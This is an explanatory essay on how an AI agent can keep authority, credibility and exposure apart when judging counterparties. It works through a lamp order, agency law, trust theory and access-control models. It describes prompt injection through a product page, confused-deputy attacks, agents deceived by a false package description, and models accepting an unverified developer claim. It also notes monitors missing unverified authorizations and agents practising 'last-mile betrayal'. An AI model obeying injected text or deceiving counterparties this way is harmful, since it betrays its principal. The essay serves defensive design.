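# Authority, credibility and exposure as separate parts of an AI agent's trust in a counterparty

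## Three questions an AI agent must answer about another party

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out with its tools and observing the outcome before planning the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a model. Such agents shop, book hotels and answer customers, so they deal with people and programs that their owners do not control.

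Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. Under the American Law Institute's definition, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) applies to AI agents, principal and agent both consent to the agent acting for the principal and under the principal's control. A counterparty is any person, business, program or other agent that the agent deals with in a task. The operating envelope is the set of conditions and limits within which the agent may act without asking. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' credentials and records, gives a machine-readable example for a shopping agent, with allowed and denied actions, a maximum value per transaction, a rate limit, a time window, an expiry date and a way to revoke the envelope.

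Suppose Dana, an office manager, asks her agent to buy forty desk lamps for at most $2,000. The agent then receives three messages. Dana's colleague Tom writes that the order should be for sixty lamps and go to the branch office. A seller offers lamps at $38 each and says that this is the lowest price in the city and that a rival's model has gone out of production. A courier firm asks for the delivery address, a mobile number and the code for the building's front door.

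An agent deciding whether to trust Tom, the seller or the courier has three questions to answer about each: whether the party may direct it (authority), whether it should believe what the party tells it (credibility), and how much of Dana's money and data it may put at risk with the party (exposure). Tom may be right about the branch's needs and have no say over the order. Even if the courier is honest, sharing the door code would still put a lot at risk.

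### Authority

Authority is the right to direct the agent, which a principal grants for a stated scope and time. Each instruction from Tom is either within his authority or outside it. Authority doesn't depend on expertise, so Dana can order any lamp she likes despite knowing nothing about lamps, and Tom may have no authority even if he knows more about them than anyone in the firm.

The limits of authority are often unclear. Older software had precise role-based permissions, whereas people give agents their authority in natural language, which, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* points out, is ambiguous and depends on context. For example, it is unclear whether "buy forty lamps" covers a surcharge for express delivery. The agent may also be only 70% sure that Dana put Tom in charge of the branch's orders. This is doubt about a fact and does not give Tom partial authority,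 so the sensible response is to ask Dana rather than buy 70% of the twenty extra lamps.

A principal can grant authority without stating it explicitly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes express, implied and ostensible authority. A principal confers express authority directly, while implied authority follows from the parties' conduct or from circumstances such as the position someone holds. Ostensible authority exists where the principal's own words or conduct have led an outsider to reasonably rely on it. The doctrine normally decides whether a representative has bound the principal to a third party, but it fits Tom's case well enough because he purports to speak for Dana. Tom arguably has ostensible authority if Dana has let him amend orders by email for months and has paid the bills. His own claim that he may amend orders does not create that authority, because the representation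 has to come from Dana.

AI developers have written comparable rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names Anthropic, operators (mostly businesses that build products on the model) and users as the three kinds of principal for Claude models. Other people and agents in a conversation are non-principals, as are documents, search results and tool outputs. The model is to treat instructions in such material as information. Under that rule, the agent learns from Tom's email that he wants sixty lamps, which is worth passing on to Dana, but it has no order to buy them.

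When several sources have authority, their instructions can conflict. An instruction hierarchy ranks message sources to decide whose instruction prevails. For example, the Chain of Command in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction an authority level, which settles conflicts among OpenAI, developers and users. The seller's price is not an instruction, so the hierarchy doesn't help the agent judge whether the price is genuine.

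Authority changes when the principal widens or revokes it, or when its term runs out. A good track record does not widen it. Tom could be right about the branch ten times in a row and would still need Dana to put him in charge.

When authority fails, the agent is hijacked, meaning that someone directs it without the right to do so. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, the seller's product page might include a line that orders every visiting agent to add a five-year warranty. Another method exploits the confused deputy problem. In the version Reid and colleagues describe, an agent without a permission persuades an agent that has it to act, and the privileged agent takes the request as sanctioned. Some defences attach an integrity label to data to show whether it came from a source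 allowed to steer actions. With such a label on the product page, the system can refuse to let the page add anything to the basket, however the request is worded.

### Credibility

Credibility is how strongly a party's statement on a given topic should change what the agent believes. ("Belief" here need mean no more than what the agent takes as true when it picks its next step.) This is a matter of degree, and Bayes' rule gives the degree an exact form:

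odds after the statement = odds before it × P(party makes the statement, if true) / P(party makes the statement, if false)

The weight of a statement is the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. For a seller who advertises the lowest price in the city regardless of the facts, this fraction is close to 1, so the claim should hardly change the agent's odds. The $38 quote deserves more weight because Dana can hold the seller to it. If the seller would quote $38 90% of the time when that is the real price, and 3% of the time when it means to charge more, the fraction is 30. The same message can therefore contain one claim that deserves a lot of weight and another that deserves almost none. The weight depends on the speaker's track record, their incentives, and how much they are in a position to know about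 the topic.

A statement by itself establishes only that the speaker made it. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) notes that formal languages for access rules have followed this principle for two decades, but language-model agents tend to lose the distinction between a claim being made and being true. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose between two competing software packages, one of which had a description falsely stating that the other was no longer under development. The agent chose the package with the false description in all 72 pairs, including the pair printed in the paper, where the rival had a more recent release and sixty-nine times the weekly downloads. When the entry also carried the publisher's valid digital signature, the agent chose it in 69 pairs. The signature proved only who had published the package, yet the model cited it in half its replies as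 a reason to believe the false statement.

Thirteen other agents fell for the trick in about half of their decisions on average, though some models were almost immune and others were fooled almost every time. The example matters for the definitions because the sentence contained no instruction. Nobody hijacked the agent, which kept serving its user, but on a false premise. A label recording that the text came from a lawful publisher would have been accurate. The seller's remark about the rival's discontinued lamp could work on Dana's agent in the same way.

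Louck and colleagues propose a test of "standing", under which a publisher may describe its own package but not a competitor's. The test governs who may give evidence about what and gives no one a right to command, though it resembles authority in that a registry lookup answers it yes or no. A seller who lies about its own products can still pass, so the agent still has to weigh the claims that the test admits.

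A party can be highly credible without having any authority over the agent. Anthropic says Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of a low-quality website, though neither has authority over Claude. Unlike authority, credibility changes with each new piece of evidence, without anyone's approval. If the lamps arrive with an invoice for $45 each instead of the quoted price, the seller's next quote should count for less. An agent that misjudges credibility can be deceived, and carry out its principal's request based on false information.

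### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of money, data or other value the principal could lose if the party fails or cheats. It depends on the stakes and terms of the deal. If the agent pays $1,520 in advance for forty lamps, Dana's exposure is $1,520, however honest the seller is. If it pays on delivery, her exposure falls to roughly the cost of a delay. Multiplying the exposure by the chance of loss gives an expected loss (2% of $1,520 is about $30). The agent can only estimate the chance, but it can often choose the exposure.

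An exposure limit is the most the agent may put at risk with one party, per transaction and in total. Say Dana allows $500 per transaction with a new seller and $1,000 in total. The agent can prepay for thirteen lamps for $494, then for thirteen more, which brings the sum at risk to $988. Exposure rises with each payment and falls as goods arrive, so the agent must wait for a delivery before it prepays for a third batch.

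Such a limit is needed even when the other party has a good record. One deceptive strategy that Reid and colleagues say agents may adopt is "last-mile betrayal", in which a party builds trust and then defects once the stakes are high. If the seller did this, its credibility would be highest when it kept the money.

Data is harder to limit than money, because a door code can't be made secret again once it is shared, whereas $494 can be refunded. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks call for stricter controls, and that tasks needing a lot of sensitive context create more ways for privacy to fail. A confidentiality label, a mark on data that shows who may receive it, lets the agent send the courier the address and withhold the code without forming any opinion of the courier. Dana's $2,000 ceiling should have a label too,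 because a seller who learned of it could ask $50 a lamp instead of $38. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for people, counts revealing the principal's limit as a breach of confidentiality.

OpenAI's November 2026 release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), describe how ChatGPT Wallet limits exposure. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before the wallet pays. Checkout then uses a substitute credential, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card details.

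Dealing with an honest party can still lead to a loss. A seller could go bankrupt with Dana's money in its account, or a courier could have a data breach.

| | Authority | Credibility | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | A set of permitted instructions | A degree of evidential weight, by topic | An amount of money, data or other value |
| Origin | A grant from the principal | Track record, incentives, knowledge of the topic | The stakes and terms of the deal |
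| What changes it | A new grant, revocation, expiry | New evidence | Payments, deliveries, disclosures |
| Failure | Hijacking | Deception | Loss |
| In the lamp order | Whether Tom may change the quantity | Whether the seller's price claim is true | What the courier could do with the door code |

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues that divides trust between agents into strength (how readily one accepts another's claims), scope (what that acceptance authorizes) and revocability (how fast permissions can be withdrawn). Strength is close to credibility, and scope is close to authority. The scheme does not treat the amount at stake as a separate part of trust, but includes it as damage when too much trust leads to over-exposure.

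Many systems use a single trust score to rank parties and grant permissions when the score passes set thresholds. *Trust Without Trusting* computes a score from signed records of past interactions. Its example envelope sets a minimum score for counterparties but lists the spending cap and allowed actions separately. A minimum score is a reasonable way to screen out strangers, but a single number cannot set permissions, partly because a seller who kept delivering on time would eventually gain authority over Dana. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) also recommends that evaluators report a profile with several dimensions instead of one score.

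### How the three depend on one another

Authority, credibility and exposure are separate but not independent, most obviously because all three depend on knowing who the other party is. If an agent mistakes an outsider with a similar email address for Tom, it gives the outsider the authority Dana granted to Tom and the credibility Tom earned by being right about the branch. A seller who can open new accounts at will gets a new exposure limit with each one.

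Reid and colleagues distinguish three grounds for relying on a party: direct knowledge of it, a third party that vouches for it, and inference from its behaviour, which the party can manipulate. On the open internet, behaviour is often the only ground available. They put some hope in attestations, which are claims about an agent that others can verify without taking the issuer's word, but the public infrastructure to issue and check them does not yet exist.

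Confirming that an email came from Tom establishes his identity, but not his authority or the truth of what he wrote. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) notes that a signature does not establish authorization and a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file) does not establish truth. He wants a recorded approval to count as evidence only if the approver's identity, role, scope of authorization, period of validity and any delegation can each be verified separately.

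The statement "I am entitled to instruct you" is a claim that the agent has to check like any other, even though it sounds like an exercise of authority. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tried a version of it on five models, and all five declined to accept a user's unsupported claim to be one of their developers. The researchers then asked the models to devise a test. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded answers that the researchers had prepared without any credential, and accepted the user as a developer.

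When the researchers asked what the new status allowed, Qwen and Mistral answered that it allowed nothing new. So a model can be wrong about who someone is and still right about what that person may do. The evidence for this is weak, since the models were only describing their permissions and had no tools to misuse, and Abbas and Xu themselves conclude that proof of identity must come from outside the conversation. A caller's knowledge of the branch's floor plan doesn't establish authority, so Dana's agent needs evidence of a grant that traces back to Dana.

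Routine summaries can drop the note that nobody verified a claimed authorization. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that many AI monitors approve risky actions far more readily once that note is gone.

Someone with authority over an agent can also tell it how much to believe another party. Anthropic lets an operator instruct Claude to believe what users say about their occupations, and Dana could likewise tell her agent to take Tom's word on how many desks the branch has. The agent would then accept Tom's desk count, but Tom would still have no authority to order lamps.

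Exposure affects how carefully the agent should check. Anthropic asks Claude to be more cautious with unverified instructions that would unlock something than with those that would make it more careful. If the message in Tom's name asks the agent to hold the order until Monday, the agent can comply and let Dana know, since a mistake would only delay the order over a weekend. If the message asks for sixty lamps at $38 each to be sent to a different address, the total of $2,280 is over Dana's budget, and the agent needs to hear from Dana herself before ordering.

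## Earlier theories that keep command, belief and risk apart

Philosophers, management scholars and security engineers had reasons to separate these questions long before AI agents existed. Philosophers wanted to know how one person's order could bind another, management scholars wanted to explain why people take risks with some partners and not others, and engineers wanted to stop programs from overwriting the wrong files. Some of their arguments apply to software almost unchanged, while others concern human minds and are only analogies for agents.

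### Orders and expert advice

Dana's order for forty lamps gives her agent a reason to act, while an electrician's remark that a lamp is unsafe gives the agent a reason to believe it. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's terms, Dana is a practical authority and the electrician a theoretical one. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* uses a meteorologist as an example of a theoretical authority. Her forecast may persuade you to take an umbrella, but she hasn't ordered you to.

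Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his "service conception", authorities are justified by helping people act on reasons that already apply to them. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, explains that an order gives a "pre-emptive" reason, which replaces some of a person's existing reasons instead of being weighed against them. Suppose the seller offers a discount from fifty lamps upwards. If Dana's figure of forty were just another consideration, the agent would weigh it against the discount and might buy fifty. Because it is an order, the agent should buy forty and at most mention the discount to her.

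Obeying someone doesn't give them authority. McMyler cites the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's point that people may treat a loved one's request as settling what to do, although love confers no right to command. Raz describes authority as a power that its holder exercises through acts such as orders, which people generally perform only to change what someone else has reason to do. In McMyler's example, if you copy a neighbour's gardening techniques, you aren't obeying the neighbour, who has told you nothing. Similarly, a web page's report that most offices buy sixty lamps isn't an order to the agent. If a page does contain an instruction to buy a warranty, the fact that some model complies doesn't create a right to give that instruction.

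Raz's account is less helpful in explaining where an agent's principal gets authority. His "normal justification thesis" holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the first person's directives than by deciding alone. Applied directly to the lamp order, this thesis could give Tom authority whenever he understands the branch's needs better than the agent does.

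In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), the philosopher David Estlund objects to inferring authority from expertise. He rejects the argument that economists should get more votes because they know best. Even if the economists are right, he argues, making them boss requires an extra premise, such as that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. On that premise, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide that. Estlund thinks expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise.

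That condition suits citizens who have to live under common laws, but Dana needs no such acceptance to control her own purchase. The agent's only reasons for buying lamps come from her, so Tom's better judgement gives him no say until she grants him one. Raz's theory explains how an order differs from advice, but the law of agency is a better guide to who may give the order.

Philosophers also disagree about whether belief works the same way. Raz thinks that to benefit from expert advice, you have to let it pre-empt your own assessment of the evidence. Zagzebski builds a theory of epistemic authority on the same parallel. McMyler agrees that such authority exists but doubts that pre-emption explains it. Raz classes pre-emptive reasons as "second-order" reasons, which do not simply outweigh other reasons, and McMyler doesn't see how a reason for belief could be second-order.

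An agent doesn't need to settle this dispute, because under Bayes' rule strong testimony has nearly the same effect as replacing the agent's other evidence. Suppose customer reviews put the odds that a lamp is safe at 20 to 1, and an inspector then reports that it is unsafe. If the inspector is 1,000 times more likely to report this when the lamp is unsafe than when it is safe, the odds of safety drop to 1 to 50, and the reviews hardly matter. However strong the evidence it provides, the inspector's report is not an order. The agent should hold the purchase because Dana wouldn't want unsafe lamps.

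### Checking the speaker and checking the claim

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, ask how people avoid being misled by one another. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and a false message may do this best. Since people keep communicating anyway, Sperber and colleagues infer that people calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us partly because everyone watches everyone else.

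The theory separates understanding from acceptance. A speaker who asserts something typically claims enough epistemic authority for the listener to believe it, and a speaker who requests something typically claims enough practical or moral authority for the listener to comply. The listener can fully understand either speaker and still reject the claim to authority. This is very close to the difference between credibility and authority for an agent, which has to read the line about the warranty to know what it says but need not act on it.

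Not all psychologists think that people separate understanding a statement from accepting it. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people accept a statement first and examine it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether "a Monishna is a star". Later experiments used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and no longer found automatic acceptance. This is good evidence that people don't always believe first, although it doesn't rule out a bias towards acceptance.

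Vigilance towards the source involves judging separately whether an informant is competent, meaning they have the information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it honestly. Both can vary with the topic and the circumstances. In one of the paper's examples, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Even three-year-olds consider an informant's past accuracy and, separately, what they have heard about the informant's character.

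People often rely on a general impression of someone because judging their trustworthiness on each topic takes effort. Sperber and colleagues cite a study by Willis and Todorov in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. A software agent has less reason to take this shortcut, since it can easily keep separate records of a seller's quotes, delivery dates and remarks about rivals.

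Vigilance towards content means checking how well a claim fits with what the listener already believes. If a trusted source contradicts a firmly held belief, the listener has to revise either the belief or their opinion of the source. Some claims need no trust because the agent can check them itself. For example, it can multiply $38 by forty and confirm a total of $1,520 even if it thinks the seller is dishonest. It can also accept an argument without trusting the seller if it can check the premises, because they give it reason to accept the conclusion.

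Epistemic vigilance is a theory of human minds, so it gives no reason to expect the same abilities in a language model. Only experiments on models can show whether they have them. But a speaker still needs both knowledge and honesty to be reliable, and a listener can sometimes check a claim without relying on the speaker. These two points are closer to logic than to psychology, so they apply to models too.

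Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, applies the theory to people judging AI output and borrows two quantities from signal detection that would also be useful for agents. Sensitivity is how well a check separates sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is where the checker sets the level of trust. An agent with poor sensitivity can't make up for it with a stricter criterion, because it will then also reject more true claims. How strict the criterion should be depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, which research on trust in organisations addresses more directly.

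### Trust and the act of taking a risk

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, found that earlier work left it unclear whether risk is a cause of trust, a result of it or the same thing. Their model separates three stages:

- **Trustworthiness** is what one party perceives in the other. It consists of ability in the relevant field, benevolence towards the trusting party, and integrity, which means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable.
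- **Trust** is a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them.
- **Risk taking** is the act that makes one vulnerable, such as letting an employee handle an important account.

Being willing to take a risk doesn't expose a person to it until they act. Before acting, they compare their level of trust with the risk they perceive, and go ahead if the trust is greater. The stakes and the available alternatives affect this decision even if the person's trust stays constant. The outcome then changes their view of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity. Mayer and colleagues offer these ideas as propositions for others to test. They argue for the distinctions but don't provide experimental evidence that people follow the model.

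Their examples show that risk and trust can occur separately. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain without trusting anyone. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Payment on delivery likewise lets Dana buy from a seller whose promises are unreliable.

Such controls also make good behaviour less informative. Mayer and colleagues warn that a strong control system can inhibit trust, because people may attribute good behaviour to the controls. If a seller has always delivered before being paid, its record shows that it can find and ship lamps, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do if paid in advance.

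The employee's account is consistent with a strict separation. The supervisor's trust leads to more authority for the employee only if the supervisor decides to hand over the account, just as Dana would have to put Tom in charge.

Two features of the model don't fit agents well. In the model, the trusting party bears its own losses, whereas an agent risks its principal's money. The willingness to be vulnerable should therefore come from Dana, the principal, and not from a disposition to trust that the agent acquired in training. The model also compares a level of trust with a level of risk without giving them a common unit.

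*A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision* (Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd, 2007) distinguishes reliability trust from decision trust. Reliability trust is the subjective probability that another party will perform an action on which one's welfare depends. Decision trust is the extent to which one is willing to depend on the other party in a given situation, even though things may go badly.

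The social scientist Diego Gambetta had combined the two. Mayer and colleagues quote his definition, in which trusting someone means that the probability of their acting helpfully is "high enough for us to consider" cooperating. The probability is reliability trust, but whether it is high enough depends on what one could gain or lose. Jøsang and co-authors illustrate this with an old rope. Someone who thinks it might snap will refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but will use it to escape a real fire. Their opinion of the rope hasn't changed, but staying in the building has become much more dangerous.

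A little algebra shows where the stakes come in. Let *p* be the probability that the seller delivers, *G* Dana's gain if it does and *L* her loss if it doesn't. Prepaying has a positive expected value if:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The left-hand side of the second inequality is reliability trust, and the stakes appear only on the right. Suppose the agent puts *p* at 0.95 and the seller wants $1,520 in advance. If the deal saves Dana $280 over the next-cheapest shop, *p* has to exceed 1,520 / 1,800, or about 0.84, so the agent should go ahead. If the seller also accepts payment on delivery and prepaying saves only $40, the threshold rises to 1,520 / 1,560, or about 0.97, and the agent should decline to prepay the same seller.

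Doubling both the gain and the loss leaves the threshold unchanged, so this calculation gives no reason to cap the size of a payment. A cap needs a further rule about how much Dana can accept losing. The seller's stakes may affect *p*, as in last-mile betrayal, although Dana's don't. Reliability trust is always trust in a specified action, so an estimate of *p* based on small orders may be too high for large ones.

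### The confused deputy and "speaks for"

In computer security, the classic case of misused authority involves no false belief at all. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It went like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX.
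2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language. They gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could update a statistics file there.
3. The company's billing file was in SYSX too.
4. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed in the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

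Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse all requests involving SYSX, because someone with rightful access might make one. A special check for the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected. Meanwhile, the rules for when a program could open a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

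He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to the program itself. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers added a command that let it "switch hats", but some applications soon needed more than two hats.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the output there, even if they knew the file's name.

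Dana's agent could become a confused deputy if it takes requests from Tom while it has access to all her files. Tom might ask it to save a delivery note under a name already used for the firm's payment records. He may be honest and unaware that the records exist, so a better estimate of his honesty wouldn't prevent the damage. A system should therefore check a request against the authority of whoever made it, not only against the powers of the program that carries it out.

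Capabilities solve less of the problem for an agent built on a language model. Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, whereas a model chooses its next action partly from the text it has read. Injected text could lead it to misuse a capability that it rightly holds. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from confused deputy attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what data may influence a protected result.

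*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), by Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows and Edward Wobber, presents a logic for tracing requests. The logic's basic statement has the form "A says s". If A "speaks for" B, the system may treat anything A says as also said by B. A server that receives a signed order can establish that the signing key speaks for Dana, that Dana therefore made the request, and that her name is on the list of people who may place orders.

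The logic also covers delegation. Tom speaks for Dana if she says he does, but his word alone doesn't establish it. Unrestricted delegation would cover everything Dana might say, so the logic includes roles, which allow her to let Tom speak for her only as a buyer of lamps. It can also express that one party is acting on behalf of another, so a file's owner can grant access to "the agent for Dana" rather than to the agent in general. Hardy's compiler had no way to indicate that it was acting on someone else's behalf.

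"Speaks for" attributes statements to someone without establishing that they are true. If Tom speaks for Dana and says that the branch has sixty desks, the system may treat this as Dana's statement, but the branch may have only fifty.

The logic also assumes that the system can reliably tell where each message came from, which is a problem for agents that feed instructions and web pages to a model as one stream of text. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a model can't reliably separate commands from data by their content, because an attacker can write data that looks like a command. They compare this to SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into fields meant for ordinary data. The remedy there was to send commands and data through separate channels. Their theorem shows only that some forged text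 will succeed with a probability above zero. It doesn't establish how often attacks work in practice, but it is enough to rule out a guarantee based on training alone.

### Who may receive secrets and who may steer

Two models from the 1970s separate the right to receive data from the right to influence a system. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published one of them in 1973, with military secrets in mind. Each program and each piece of data has a secrecy level. A program may read data at or below its own level and write only to places at or above it. *User and Process Identity in Access Control* explains that the restriction on writing, known as the \*-property, is meant to stop a program with access to a secret from leaking it to a program without access.

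Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects data from corruption by reversing both rules. A program may read only data of equal or higher integrity and write only to places of equal or lower integrity. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) note in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that prompt injection violates the reading rule, because untrusted text reaches the part of the system that decides what to do.

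| | A program may read data if | A program may write data if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy level) | program's level ≥ data's level | data's level ≥ program's level |
| Biba (integrity level) | data's level ≥ program's level | program's level ≥ data's level |

A system can't enforce both models with one set of levels. A program could read or write data only if its level were at least as high as the data's and also no higher, so the two levels would have to be equal. Programs and data at different levels couldn't interact at all, so a useful system needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity.

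An outside auditor who checks the accounts of Dana's firm may see every invoice, including prices that the firm keeps secret from its suppliers, so Dana's agent may send the invoices over. The auditor's report comes back with a comment that the lamp seller has a new bank account. The comment may be the auditor's mistake, or someone may have tampered with the file. Either way, permission to read the invoices doesn't give the auditor the right to change where payments go, and the agent shouldn't redirect any money because of the comment. Conversely, the firm's safety officer may decide which lamps the agent can buy without being entitled to know Dana's card number.

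Biba's rule is too strict for an agent to follow all the time. A shopping agent, for example, has to read prices on pages it doesn't trust. Seip and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for a software package and finds its name in a forum post. Under strict isolation, the agent could never install the package. Agents that use integrity labels therefore need a controlled way to let checked values through.

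The rule also treats instructions and claims alike, because it depends only on where the data came from. It would block the seller's order to add a warranty, its false remark about a rival and its accurate price. To decide which claims to let through, the agent needs a way to judge their credibility. Bell–LaPadula similarly covers whether the auditor may have the invoices, but not how much the firm would lose if thieves broke into the auditor's office.

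### Which theory supports which boundary

| Theory | Boundary it supports | What it leaves open for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raz on practical and theoretical authority | Authority and credibility | Whose orders count in a given task |
| Epistemic vigilance (Sperber and colleagues) | Authority and credibility; also speaker and claim | Whether models have any such vigilance |
| Mayer and colleagues | Credibility and exposure | How to measure trust and risk in the same unit |
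| Jøsang and co-authors on reliability and decision trust | Credibility and exposure | Who may give orders; how large a loss is acceptable |
| The confused deputy (Hardy) | One party's authority and another's | What happens when text persuades a model to misuse its own powers |
| "Speaks for" (Lampson and co-authors) | Authority and credibility | How to tell where text came from once it is all in one stream |
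| Bell–LaPadula together with Biba | Authority and exposure, for data only | Which claims are true; any loss of money |

None of these works proposes exactly the division into authority, credibility and exposure. The three factors in Mayer and colleagues' model (ability, benevolence and integrity) all concern what makes a party trustworthy, and none is a right to command. Sperber and colleagues distinguish claims to be believed from claims to be obeyed, but set no limit on what a listener should put at risk. The security models control who may steer a system and who may receive its data, but do not cover whether anyone is telling the truth. The three-part division combines distinctions that these fields drew separately. Its support is strongest where two fields drew the same distinction for different reasons, as philosophers and security engineers did with authority and credibility.

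## Why a single trust score cannot set an agent's permissions

Suppose Dana's agent manages her calendar and her medical records. Her colleague Tom may move her meetings but may not see the records. Her doctor may see the records but may not move the meetings. If the agent gives each person one trust score and grants each permission when the score reaches a threshold, it can't treat both of them correctly. Better data or a better formula for the score won't fix this, because the problem is logical.

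### One score makes permissions nested

Tom's trust score is *t* and the doctor's is *d*. The agent lets anyone with a score of at least *m* move meetings, and anyone with a score of at least *r* see the records.

1. Tom may move meetings but not see the records, so *m* ≤ *t* < *r*.
2. The doctor may see the records but not move meetings, so *r* ≤ *d* < *m*.
3. Together these make *m* both smaller and larger than *r*, which is impossible.

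For any two parties and any list of permissions, the party with the higher score passes every threshold that the other passes, so it gets all of the other's permissions and perhaps some more. Because the permission sets are nested in this way, one score with fixed thresholds can produce at most eleven of the 1,024 possible sets of ten permissions.

There are two ways around the proof, but both give up the single trust score. The agent could keep a separate score for each permission, so it would no longer have just one. Or it could add upper limits, so that only people who score between 0.5 and 0.7 may move meetings. Tom at 0.6 and the doctor at 0.9 would then get the right permissions, but Tom would lose permission to move meetings if he became trustworthy enough to score above 0.7. His score would then serve to identify him, not to measure how much the agent trusts him.

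NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 network security guide from the US standards institute, describes two ways to decide access. A score-based system adds up weighted data about a request and grants access if the total exceeds the resource's threshold. A criteria-based system grants access only if the request meets every item on a list, which the organisation should draw up independently for each resource. Lists can handle Dana's case easily, with "Dana's treating doctor" on one and "colleague with calendar rights" on another. A score can do so only if it changes with the resource, which means giving each person more than one score.

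*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft company blog, describes a toolkit that scores AI agents from 0 to 1,000 and sorts them into four nested "rings", modelled on a computer processor's privilege levels. By default, an agent below 400 can only read. A score of 400 gives access to standard tools, 700 adds coordination with other agents, and 900 gives full access, including the power to modify policies. New agents start at the bottom and earn their way up, so the scheme turns a track record into authority. Because the thresholds are themselves part of the policy, an agent with a good enough record could in principle rewrite the rules that promoted it.

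In Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification from the following month, no score is enough to admit an agent to the top ring. Operations in that ring need a human engineer's attestation, and the ring below it requires "consensus" as well as a score above 0.95. The specification adds these separate checks of authority because the score isn't enough.

The lower rings are still nested. The draft requires the lowest ring for actions that only read data and the next ring up for reversible changes. Moving one of Dana's meetings is reversible, and looking at her medical records is reading, so anyone who may move her meetings may also read her records unless another control prevents it. The classification also treats reading as the safest kind of action, although a disclosure cannot be reversed.

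A more refined approach sets the threshold according to the action's risk. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in language-model agents, rates an action for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far its effects could spread, and takes the highest rating as its risk. The action goes ahead if its risk does not exceed the current level of trust. This is a sensible way to choose thresholds, but the proof holds for all thresholds. If the records have a risk of 0.8 and a calendar change has a risk of 0.3, a doctor whom the agent trusts enough for the records can also rearrange Dana's week.

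### Averages and minimums

Most scores combine several components, and how they combine them determines which mistake the agent makes. The doctor might score 0 for authority, because Dana hasn't given the doctor the right to direct the agent, 0.95 for credibility, and 0.8 for permitted exposure, because the agent may show the doctor most of the records. Tom might score 1 for authority over the calendar, 0.6 for credibility, and 0 for permitted exposure.

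| Rule | Tom | Doctor | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.53 | 0.58 | The doctor can move any meeting that Tom can |
| Average with half the weight on authority | 0.65 | 0.44 | Tom can see any records that the doctor can |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Neither gets anything with a threshold above zero |

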